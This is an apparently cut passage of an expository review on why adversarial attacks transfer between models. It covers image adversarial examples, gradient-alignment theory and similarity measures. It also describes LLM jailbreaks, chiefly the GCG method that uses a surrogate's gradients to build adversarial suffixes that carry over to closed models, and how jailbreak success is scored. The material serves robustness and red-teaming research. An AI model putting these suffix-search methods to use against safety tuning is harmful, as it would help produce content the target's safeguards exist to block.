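# Why Some AI Models Resist Attacks Crafted on Other Models

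## What a transferred attack is and how resistance to it is measured

A transferred attack is an input that an attacker prepares on one machine-learning model, the surrogate, and then uses against another, the target. Attackers work this way when they cannot inspect the target. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) private, but anyone can download an open-weight model and experiment on it. Some attacks carry over to the target and many do not, and the success rate varies enormously from one pair of models to the next.

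### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

Research on transferred attacks began with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees nothing wrong, yet a classifier mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such images by searching for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. Other networks, not used in the search, often mislabeled the same images too. In one test with six small classifiers of handwritten digits, each classifier failed on 100% of the images altered against itself, but resistance to images altered against the other five varied. A plain linear classifier failed on between 23.4% and 87.1% of those images, while a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct its inputs) failed on between 2% and 34.4%.

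Attacks of this kind usually follow the input gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a model's loss (its measure of error) changes as each pixel changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $x$ the image and $y$ its correct label. Every pixel moves by the same amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The limit on the size of the change is called the perturbation budget. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, this step shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, so a change too small to see in any one pixel adds up over thousands of them. Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that attacks transfer because a perturbation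 only needs to point roughly along the target's gradient, and models that learn the same task end up with similar gradients.

Attacks can transfer even when one or both models are not neural networks. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) prepared attacks on five kinds of digit classifier and tested them across kinds. Depending on the surrogate, the neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the altered digits, and the decision tree between 47.20% and 89.29%. These figures are not fully comparable, because the attack prepared on the decision tree made much smaller changes than the others. They also trained a simple surrogate for each of two commercial classifiers, using 800 queries to each, and the resulting attacks fooled Amazon's service 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%.

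For language models, the counterpart is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Developers train the model to refuse after pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. They use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, or preference optimization, in which it learns from judgments about which of several responses is better, or both.

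Many jailbreaks are ordinary writing, such as a role-play scenario, but the best-studied ones in research on transfer are machine-made. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which searches for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens to add to a harmful request. Because text can't be changed in tiny steps as an image can, GCG uses the surrogate's gradient to shortlist token substitutions, keeps the one that makes a compliant reply most likely, and repeats. The resulting suffix is often gibberish. Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes from open models also worked on models they could not inspect. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tried such suffixes on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* and found that transfer was erratic.

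### Target effect and pair effect

An attack may fail to transfer because the target is hard to attack in general, or merely because the target differs from the surrogate used. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) separates these possibilities mathematically. In its analysis, an attack's success depends partly on the target's own sensitivity and partly on how well the surrogate's gradients align with the target's. Here, "target effect" means resistance that a target shows regardless of the surrogate, and "pair effect" means the part of transfer that depends on how a particular surrogate and target are related.

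The invented figures below show the difference. In this example, surrogate A and target Y come from the same pretrained model, and the other models are unrelated.

| Attack success rate (invented) | Target X | Target Y | Target Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared on surrogate A | 5% | 70% | 72% |
| Prepared on surrogate B | 4% | 9% | 68% |
| Prepared on surrogate C | 6% | 11% | 70% |

Target X resists attacks from every surrogate, which is a target effect. Target Y resists attacks from B and C but not from A. This is a pair effect, because A's attacks work no better than B's or C's against X and Z, so A's success against Y cannot be explained by A producing stronger attacks in general. An experimenter who had only surrogate B would see success rates of 4% and 9% and conclude that X and Y were about equally safe. Distinguishing the two effects therefore requires testing each target with several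 surrogates, preferably including at least one closely related to the target.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one that had undergone adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set. Attacks crafted on the ordinary network caused errors on 19.6% of images in the adversarially trained one, while attacks in the opposite direction caused errors on 40.9%. Any symmetric measure of similarity between the two models is the same in both directions, so similarity alone cannot explain the gap. The adversarially trained network was either a harder target or a better surrogate for crafting attacks, and a comparison of one pair of models cannot show which.

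Resistance to transferred attacks is also weak evidence of resistance to direct attacks, which an attacker optimizes on the target itself using its weights. Demontis and colleagues treat the direct attack as the worst case that a defender should plan for. In the 2013 experiment, the autoencoder-based classifier had an error rate of at most 34.4% on attacks crafted on other models, but 100% on attacks crafted on itself. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives a company some protection, which it loses if the weights leak.

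Occasionally, transferred attacks succeed more often than direct ones. Goodfellow's adversarially trained network erred on 17.9% of direct attacks and 19.6% of transferred ones, so the direct attack was not the worst case. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports the same pattern for networks trained against this one-step attack and attributes it to gradient masking. Training leaves the network with gradients that mislead the attacker, but its weak spots remain, and an attacker can still find them using a surrogate whose gradients are not masked. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes several defenses accepted at a single conference in 2018 that turned out to rely on masking and were broken soon afterwards. A low error rate under direct attack is therefore convincing only if transferred attacks also fail.

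Some language models resist both kinds of attack. When Meade and colleagues ran GCG directly on Llama2-13B-Chat, a safety-tuned model from Meta, the rate of harmful responses rose by only 4 percentage points on average. That looks like a target effect, although a different direct attack might have succeeded.

### What counts as a success

Published success rates depend on several choices that have nothing to do with the models. One is whether to subtract the model's error rate without any attack. The 2013 digit experiment included a linear classifier with such heavy regularization (a penalty on large weights) that it performed badly on everything. It misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images and 21.1% to 35.2% of the images altered to fool other models. Attacks from four of the five surrogates therefore raised its error rate by less than four percentage points, although the rates before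 subtraction suggest moderate transfer.

The same problem arises with chatbots. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, Meade and colleagues found that the open model Koala-7B gave harmful responses to 32% with no attack, whereas Llama2-7B-Chat gave none. A rate of 40% under attack would be a rise of 8 points for Koala and 40 for Llama. They therefore report the rise, which isolates the suffix's effect. But Koala's rate can rise by at most 68 points, and because Meade and colleagues count any fall as zero, their results don't show when a suffix makes a model more cautious.

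The number of responses matters at least as much. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal once and compliance the next time. If each response has probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in $m$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^m.$$

For $p = 0.01$, this comes to about 10% with ten tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calculates that it reaches 98% with 392 tries. A second target with $p = 0.3$ would score practically 100%, so the two would look alike even though each attempt is thirty times as likely to succeed on the second. Counting the best of many responses is reasonable if the attacker can keep trying, but comparing the result with a single-attempt rate from another study is a mistake that can change conclusions. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that changing the number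 and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) use both kinds of score. They draw ten responses to each prompt, and a judge model rates each response from 0 to 1. The mean score on the surrogate measures the jailbreak's strength, and the highest score on the target determines whether it transferred, with 0.5 as the threshold.

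Measuring an attack's success also requires a way to decide whether a response is harmful. Early work on GCG used keyword matching. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes the rule as counting an attack as successful if the response contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This rule wrongly counts nonsense as a success, and it counts a fully harmful answer as a refusal if the answer mentions that the act is "illegal", because that word is on the list.

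The alternative is a judge, a second language model that reads the response and checks whether it contains what the attacker wanted. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) proposed a judge that scores both willingness and usefulness, and found that earlier automated methods had greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. This is partly because jailbreaks that get past safety tuning tend to make the model less capable, so it complies but gives an answer of little use. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeating unaltered requests reached 100% success by the keyword rule, 50% by a judge model, and an estimated 42% by informal human review.

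Judges also disagree with one another. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluation methods built on the same model and found that they differed substantially in how well they matched human labels. The methods that broke the judgment into parts did best. Keyword matching probably overstates the success of transferred attacks in particular, because a suffix tuned to another model may only confuse the target, and a confused reply seldom contains an apology.

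### How similar are two models?

Testing for a pair effect requires a numerical measure of how similar two models are. Most such measures compare representations. A representation is the vector of activations that encodes an input at a given layer. Angell and colleagues, for instance, use the activations at the last token of a prompt, four-fifths of the way through the layers.

The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is $u \cdot v / (\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Comparing vectors from two models this way makes sense only if each coordinate means the same thing in both. Input gradients meet this condition because both models read the same pixels, so the next section uses a cosine to measure gradient alignment. The coordinates of internal activations generally do not match across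 models. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, and that researchers who want to use cosine similarity on representations first rotate one space to fit the other.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, avoids the issue by comparing relationships between inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, take the same inputs through both models, compute within each model how similar every input is to every other, and then ask how well the two tables of similarities agree. With the centered representations as rows of matrices $X$ and $Y$, the linear version is

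$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1.

Mutual nearest-neighbor similarity compares models only by which inputs lie closest together in each. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, list the $k$ nearest neighbors of each input in each model and average the share of neighbors that the two lists have in common. Angell and colleagues divide the number of shared neighbor links by the number found in either model, which gives lower scores for the same agreement, such as one-third where Huh's version gives 0.5.

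Rotating a model's representations can change their cosine similarity to the originals, but not CKA or mutual nearest-neighbor similarity. Suppose one model represents each input as $(a, b)$ and a second rotates that vector by 90 degrees to $(-b, a)$. The dot product of the two vectors is $-ab + ba = 0$, so their cosine similarity is 0 for every input, as if the models had nothing in common. But the rotation preserves all distances and angles between inputs. Both models therefore have the same table of similarities between inputs, so CKA is 1, and each input has the same neighbors in both, so mutual nearest-neighbor similarity is also 1.

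Scores between the extremes are harder to interpret. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that nearest-neighbor similarity rises to 1 as $k$ approaches the number of inputs, whatever the models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) calculated what unrelated representations would score by chance. For Huh's nearest-neighbor measure with $n$ inputs, the chance score is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 with the 100 neighbors and 10,000 prompts that Angell and colleagues used. For CKA, it grows with the width of the layer relative to the number of inputs, so wide models score as similar even when they are unrelated. Taking the best match over many pairs of layers inflates either score further. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling which input goes with which and measuring how high the scores still get. After the correction, much of the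 apparent convergence of larger models under measures like CKA disappeared, but the agreement on neighbors remained. Anyone claiming that attacks transfer better between large models because their raw CKA is higher would have to rule out that the score mostly reflects the models' width.

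## Mathematical analysis: the target's sensitivity and its alignment with the surrogate

Demontis and colleagues derive the division into target effect and pair effect by treating the target's loss as linear near the input, so that the effect of a perturbation depends only on the input gradient.

Call the target's input gradient $g$ and the surrogate's $\hat g$. If an attacker adds a small perturbation $\delta$ to an image $x$, the target's loss becomes approximately

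$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta^{\top} g.$$

The attacker would like to make the last term as large as possible but cannot see $g$. They maximize the surrogate's loss instead, for which the same approximation gives a rise of $\delta^{\top}\hat g$, subject to a limit $\epsilon$ on the length of $\delta$. The best choice points along $\hat g$ and uses the whole budget:

$$\hat\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert}.$$

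Putting this perturbation into the first equation gives the rise in the target's loss:

$$\Delta\ell \approx \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g^{\top} g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert} = \epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the target's gradient, $\lVert g\rVert$, is the same whatever the surrogate, so it produces a target effect. The cosine is the gradient alignment, and it produces a pair effect. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out. Since a cosine is at most 1, the rise is at most $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert$, which is what a direct attack achieves.

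Suppose the target's gradient is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the budget is 0.1. The table gives the rise in loss for three surrogates, and then for a second target whose gradient is half as long.

| Surrogate's gradient | Cosine | Rise for target (3, 4) | Rise for target (1.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), equivalent to a direct attack | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

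An attack fools the target only if it raises the loss enough to move the image across the decision boundary. With the loss that Demontis and colleagues use, a two-class classifier is right when the loss is negative and wrong when it is positive. If an image starts with a loss of −0.4, the direct attack raises it to 0.1 and succeeds, while the attack from the surrogate $(1, 0)$ raises it only to −0.1 and fails. To reach the boundary, the direct attack needs a budget of 0.08 and the transferred attack needs about 0.133. In general, a transferred attack needs $1/\cos\theta$ times the budget of a direct one, so a target that seems to resist a surrogate's attacks at one budget may be fooled at a larger one.

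The cosine measures alignment exactly only when the limit applies to the overall length of the perturbation. Many attacks on images, such as the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, limit the change to each pixel instead, and the target's loss then rises by $\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\hat g)^{\top} g$. In the example, a direct attack would raise the loss by 0.7, and an attack computed from the surrogate $(4, -3)$ would lower it by 0.1 instead of leaving it unchanged. The change in loss still depends on the target's sensitivity and its alignment with the surrogate, but the measure of alignment is slightly different.

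### The variability of the surrogate's loss

The derivation assumes one straight step. Attackers usually take many, climbing the surrogate's loss until they reach a local peak, and the target may have no peak in the same place. Demontis and colleagues therefore add a third quantity, the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point when the surrogate's training data change:

$$V(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\hat\ell(x,y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\hat\ell(x,y)\big]^2.$$

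Here $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over surrogates trained on different samples of the same kind of data. If three such surrogates each have a loss of 0.2 on an image, the variance is zero. If their losses are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, the average is still 0.2 but the variance is about 0.047, and a peak found on one of them may well be due to chance in its training sample.

Simpler surrogates vary less from one training sample to another. Regularization leaves a model less room to fit the quirks of its sample, so its loss surface is closer to the one any model of the task would learn. The surface also has fewer small peaks where an attack can get stuck. Digits altered to fool simple surrogates look more distorted because the attack changed them more before it stopped. Averaging the gradients of several surrogates similarly reduces variation.

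Regularization thus shrinks a model's gradients, making it harder to attack, and stabilizes its loss surface, making it a better surrogate. Both effects could contribute to the asymmetry that Goodfellow and colleagues found between their ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

### Tests on digits, malware and faces

Demontis and colleagues first tested the analysis on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 others, altered 1,000 test images, and repeated this ten times with different splits of the data. The classifiers were linear and nonlinear support vector machines (SVMs, which look for the widest gap between two classes), logistic regression, ridge regression, neural networks with two hidden layers, and random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees. Each had a high-complexity and a low-complexity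 version. For the neural networks, the two versions differed only in regularization strength, with a weight decay of 0 for high complexity and 0.01 for low.

In all five model families that have gradients, the low-complexity version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under direct attack (p < 0.01 for each family). Low-complexity surrogates also produced attacks that transferred better (p < 0.01 for each family). They did almost as well when trained on a fifth of the data. An attacker therefore doesn't need to query the target or have much data, as long as the data resemble the target's.

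Gradient alignment correlated significantly with the ratio between the target's error under transferred attack and its error under direct attack. This is close to what the formula predicts, since dividing the rise in loss from a transferred attack by the rise from a direct one leaves only the cosine between the two models' gradients. Alignment also correlated with how closely the perturbation made on the surrogate resembled the one made on the target. It is quick to compute because it doesn't require running an attack, but it does require the target's gradient. Researchers with access to both models can therefore use it to explain transfer, but an attacker without access to the target can't use it to choose a surrogate.

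Gradient size is comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. The high-complexity logistic regression had the largest gradients of any classifier in the digit tests, yet it was not the most vulnerable. One reason is scale. Doubling a classifier's output score doubles its gradient, but it also doubles the distance in loss between each image and the decision boundary, so the same attacks succeed. A large gradient indicates vulnerability only relative to that distance. The formula is therefore less useful for comparing architectures, because a difference in gradient size between, say, a linear model and a neural network may have no bearing on which is more vulnerable.

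The derivation does not apply to random forests, because their output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. They were highly vulnerable to digits altered to attack other models. In one tree, a branch depended on whether a pixel's value exceeded 0.002, and an attack that moved the pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed the classification. Perturbations spread over the whole image are likely to cross at least one such threshold on every path through a tree.

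The second test used Android apps, each described by 5,000 features that record, for example, whether the app has a certain permission or suspicious web address. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but remove none, so that the malware would still work. Simpler targets again resisted direct attacks better, attacks crafted on simpler surrogates again transferred better, and all the differences were significant at the 5% level. Random forests, however, were much more robust than in the first test, because adding a few features rarely affects every tree. A model type's vulnerability can thus depend on the kind of change the attacker is allowed to make.

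Faces were used only to test poisoning attacks, in which the attacker adds examples to the training data to degrade the resulting model. The same derivation applies, with the loss on clean validation data replacing the loss on one image. Simpler surrogates no longer had an advantage in these attacks. On faces, with 300 training images, high- and low-complexity surrogates did not differ significantly (p from 0.11 to 0.75). On digits, the best surrogates were mostly those that matched the target's complexity, and among SVMs a more variable loss was even associated with better transfer. Alignment mattered for both kinds of attack, so it has broader support than the other property that involves the surrogate.

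### Shared directions and shared data

The surrogate's gradient rarely matches the target's closely, but an attack can transfer without a close match. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) worked out how many mutually perpendicular directions an attacker can use. Suppose a perturbation succeeds whenever its cosine with the target's gradient is at least $\alpha$. The squared cosines between one vector and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\alpha^2$ of these directions can succeed (or as many as the input has dimensions, if that is fewer). When the direct attack raises the loss five times as much as necessary, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the maximum is 25.

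They then counted these directions in networks that classify handwritten digits. For two fully connected networks, they found an average of 44 perpendicular perturbations per image that fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. Two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, shared far fewer directions. About 15 worked on the surrogate and only 2 on the target, although random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

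Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the models' decision boundaries lie. In the direction of an attack, the boundary of an ordinary network was 1.64 units from the image on average, and the boundary of a second ordinary network was another 0.32 units away. The gap nearly doubled, to 0.63 units, when the second network had undergone an early form of adversarial training. This training had still hardly moved the boundary, since an attacker allowed to change the image by 5 units needs only about 2.3 to cross both.

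Boundaries may lie so close together because of the data. Tramèr and colleagues took images of 3s and 7s and shifted each one toward the average image of the other class, without using any model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one (which can also use products of pixels), from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. They proved that this shift must fool a model with some probability if the model relies on the difference between the class averages and its internal features preserve the direction of the shift. The convolutional network did not meet the second condition, and the shift fooled it least often.

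Attacks do not always transfer between models, even when both are vulnerable. Linear and quadratic classifiers of 3s and 7s originally shared more than 60% of their adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues then added a clue to two central pixels, giving them opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The quadratic classifier can use the clue by multiplying the pixels, but the linear classifier cannot. After training on the altered images, both classifiers were still vulnerable to small direct attacks, but the attacks no longer transferred. The quadratic classifier now depended on the two pixels and the linear one on the rest of the image. Because the two had similar tasks, identical data and comparable vulnerability, the resistance came entirely from the difference in what they had learned to rely on.

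### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

*TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of models to resist transfer, shows that making the models' gradients perpendicular is not a sufficient defense on its own. The formula suggests that an attack on one such model would do nothing to another, but gradients that are perpendicular at the original image may point in more similar directions before the attack has gone far. Two decision boundaries can even run side by side in fine zigzags, with perpendicular gradients almost everywhere, so that a perturbation that crosses one soon crosses the other.

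The analysis therefore adds smoothness. A model is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of distance in the input, and a linear model has $\beta = 0$. For an attack that aims at a particular wrong label, the probability of transfer is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\bar S}{2}}\right)-\beta\epsilon^2},$$

provided the denominator is positive. Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the two models' average losses on clean data, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either assigns to the wrong label before the attack, $B$ is an upper limit on the size of the gradients, and $\bar S$ is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients on any input. Larger gradients, better alignment and less smoothness all raise the bound.

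The balance can be illustrated with invented numbers. If the clean losses sum to 0.1, with $\ell_{\min}=2$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $B=5$, the upper bound on transfer between linear models is 10% when their gradients are identical and 8.7% when they are perpendicular. With $\beta=50$, the bounds are 20% and 15.5% respectively. In this example, uneven models with perpendicular gradients have a weaker guarantee against transfer than linear models with identical gradients. *TRS* also gives a lower bound on transfer, which rises with the lowest cosine between the gradients. The two bounds move closer together as the models become smoother, so alignment is most informative about transfer between smooth models.

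These bounds are hard to apply to a real network because they depend on the worst case over all inputs. A single image with parallel gradients puts $\bar S$ at 1, even if the gradients are perpendicular everywhere else. The experiments are more informative. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a group of models trained only for perpendicular gradients classified 0% of images correctly under a strong direct attack. Adding a smoothness penalty raised this to 50.5%. But the penalty shrinks the gradients around each image, which also makes each model in the group harder to attack individually. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the target's lower sensitivity, and the comparison doesn't show how much.

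### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Smoother targets may not always be safer against transferred attacks. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Lower rates tend to produce less smooth models. When they cut the rate for a CIFAR-10 classifier from 0.1 to 0.0001, its accuracy under transferred attack rose from 0% to 48%. Its accuracy fell from 95% to 83% on clean images, and from 26% to 13% under attacks that query the target repeatedly.

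The formula can accommodate both this result and that of Demontis and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. Suppose the target in the earlier example is rougher, with a gradient of length 10 instead of 5, and the cosine between its gradient and the surrogate's is 0.2 instead of 0.6. The target is then more sensitive to a direct attack, which adds 1.0 to the loss instead of 0.5, but less sensitive to an attack transferred from that surrogate, which adds 0.2 instead of 0.3.

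Zimmer and Karame offer a proof that less smooth targets have a smaller upper bound on transfer, using a version of the *TRS* bound with separate terms for each model. Roughness by itself raises that bound, so the conclusion holds only if the gradients become dissimilar enough to outweigh this effect. The experiments support the conclusion for ten surrogates trained with default settings. An attacker who trained surrogates at the target's low learning rate might recover some of the lost alignment. The protection would then depend on both models, not just the target, and on keeping the training recipe secret.

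Adversarial training can lower a target's sensitivity while raising its alignment with similarly trained surrogates. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which regions of an image different classifiers are sensitive to. The overlap was consistently positive between adversarially trained classifiers, even with different architectures, but near zero when either classifier was ordinary. Attacks also transferred better among the adversarially trained classifiers, where a standard attack did about as well as the strongest method designed for transfer. If adversarial training halves the size of a target's gradient but doubles its cosine similarity with the gradient of a similarly trained surrogate, the two changes cancel. The target's resistance therefore depends on whether the attacker's surrogate had the same kind of training, and a slightly robust surrogate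 can be more dangerous than an ordinary one.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) extends the theory beyond a single surrogate-target pair by treating the surrogates and possible targets as random draws from two populations of models. It shows that the gap between an attack's success on the surrogates and on the targets is bounded by how differently the two populations respond to attacked inputs. This gives a reason to prepare attacks on varied surrogates, but an attacker would need to know the population of targets to compute the bound.

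Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, ask when one attack can defeat every possible defender with limited computing power. Their attacker sends a batch of inputs, and the attack succeeds if every such defender answers the batch mostly wrongly and cannot tell it from ordinary inputs. Their defender publishes a model and a rule for flagging suspicious inputs. For any classification task that is learnable with modest resources, they proved that at least one of two things exists:

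- an attack that uses about $S$ units of computation and beats every defender with less than roughly $\sqrt S$;
- a defense that uses about $S$ units and withstands every attacker with less than roughly $\sqrt S$.

Ignoring constants, a quadratic advantage means a trillion units against a million. For generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers, there is a constructed case in which neither exists when the advantage is slightly less than quadratic. That result relies on cryptographic assumptions. In the same setting, a defender who uses extra computation after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat any model fixed in advance.

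The theorem shows what is possible in principle, but not which of two existing models will resist an attack. It also applies to arbitrary inputs, whereas the gradient analysis applies to small perturbations. But it implies that resistance to transfer can depend on how much a model computes when it answers, a property that input gradients alone would not reveal.

### Where the linear approximation fails

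The gradient analysis depends on the target's gradient staying roughly the same over the whole perturbation. The exact change in loss adds up the gradient along the way:

$$\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)=\int_0^1 \delta^{\top}\,\nabla\ell(x+t\delta)\,dt.$$

For a $\beta$-smooth model, the linear formula can be off by up to $\beta\epsilon^2/2$. With a budget of 0.1 and $\beta=50$, the error can reach 0.25, which could nearly cancel the rise of 0.3 in the earlier example or almost double it. Gradient masking is an extreme case, because a gradient close to zero at the image makes the formula predict almost no effect.

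In modern image classifiers, gradients change quickly as the image changes. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) measured the cosine between a model's gradient at an image and its gradient after adding random noise of at most 1/255 of the pixel range. For eight ordinary classifiers of photographs, the average cosine ranged from 0.36 to 0.90, with 0.64 for the widely used ResNet-50. For three adversarially trained classifiers, it was 0.98 or higher. Jiang and Chen's attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255, so an ordinary model's gradient may differ greatly from its gradient at the original image long before the attack is finished. A linear formula may have worked well in the digit and malware tests of Demontis and colleagues partly because the networks had only two hidden layers.

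Jiang and Chen also tested whether alignment predicts which images change from failed attacks to successful ones, or the reverse, when the attack randomly resizes the image at each step. Alignment at the original image had no significant relationship with these changes in any of eight pairs of models, but alignment averaged over the attack's ten steps had a significant, modest correlation with them in all eight (median 0.22). This suggests that for deep networks, researchers should measure alignment along the attack's path. It does not refute the correlations of Demontis and colleagues, who compared pairs of models using averages over many images.

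The analysis is harder still to apply to text. Replacing a token swaps its entire embedding (the vector the model uses to represent it), and that step may be too large for a linear approximation to be accurate. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist candidate replacements. Tramèr and colleagues had a similar problem with malware, where features are either present or absent. Most of their methods for finding several independent attack directions could not easily produce valid changes, so they switched to one that selects whole features.

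Discrete inputs don't by themselves rule out this analysis, because Demontis and colleagues confirmed their main results on malware with discrete features. In their tests, however, each feature meant the same thing to both classifiers. Language models from different developers often split text into different tokens, and each learns its own embeddings, so the cosine between their gradients usually has no meaning. Internal activations also lack shared coordinates, and *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) uses a linear formula to show that strong transfer between randomly rotated representations becomes exponentially unlikely as their dimension grows. A jailbreak also has to change a long sequence of word choices, while an attack on a classifier only has to change one label. CKA and mutual nearest-neighbor similarity can compare language models without shared coordinates, but the derivation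 doesn't connect these measures to the success of an attack.

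## Controlled experiments: image classifiers trained to differ in one respect

An experimenter who trains the models can change one thing about them and see whether attacks transfer better or worse. Most researchers who have done this with image classifiers were looking for a better surrogate, so they varied the surrogate's training but not the target's.

Their results are still relevant to targets, because the cosine between two models' gradients is the same whichever model is the target. If a training method makes a surrogate's gradients poorly aligned with those of ordinary models, a target trained that way will be just as poorly aligned with an ordinary surrogate. This reasoning doesn't apply to sensitivity, which depends only on the target's gradient, so a change that makes little difference in a surrogate may matter a great deal in a target.

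### Shared data and shared tasks

Two classifiers may resemble each other because they learned from the same images or because they learned the same task. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied how much the models' datasets and tasks overlapped and compared the resulting representations using CKA. Similarity rose with both kinds of overlap. They also calculated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information with similarity was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 for the two together.

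That version of the paper included no attacks. Vu, Li and colleagues added them for vision models in the final version, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, which they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026. Adversarial examples transferred more easily between models with more similar representations.

The evidence that data overlap makes representations more similar is stronger than the evidence that similarity helps attacks transfer. The experimenters set the overlap, so they can attribute the rise in similarity to it. They did not set similarity directly, so its link with transfer is an association. Shared data might make representations similar and separately align the input gradients, and the aligned gradients might cause the transfer. In that case, making a target's representations look different without changing its gradients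 would not make it more resistant.

Keeping a target's training images private does not make it safe, since Demontis and colleagues could train effective surrogates on images of the same kind. Shared pretraining can also matter, as *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found for classifiers that spot faked images.

Training the models on different tasks also gives limited protection. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* examines the extreme case, in which the surrogate and target have no labels in common. The attacks were targeted: they aimed for a particular wrong label, which is usually harder than causing any error. They could still reliably produce a variety of the target's labels. Attacks on the surrogate's intermediate features appeared to work better than attacks on its output layer. This makes sense if networks with different labels still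 detect many of the same features in an image and differ mainly in how their final layers use them.

### Fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that the models share a reliance on the many faint patterns in images that people don't notice but that do predict the label. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts well, and an attack works by altering these patterns.

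Their definitions treat a feature as any number $f(x)$ computed from the image. With two classes labeled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst perturbation that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

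Suppose the first average is 0.2, and a perturbation within the budget can shift $f$ by 0.5 in either direction. The feature is useful because it predicts the label on clean images, but it is not robust because an attacker can bring the average down to −0.3, where the feature predicts the wrong label.

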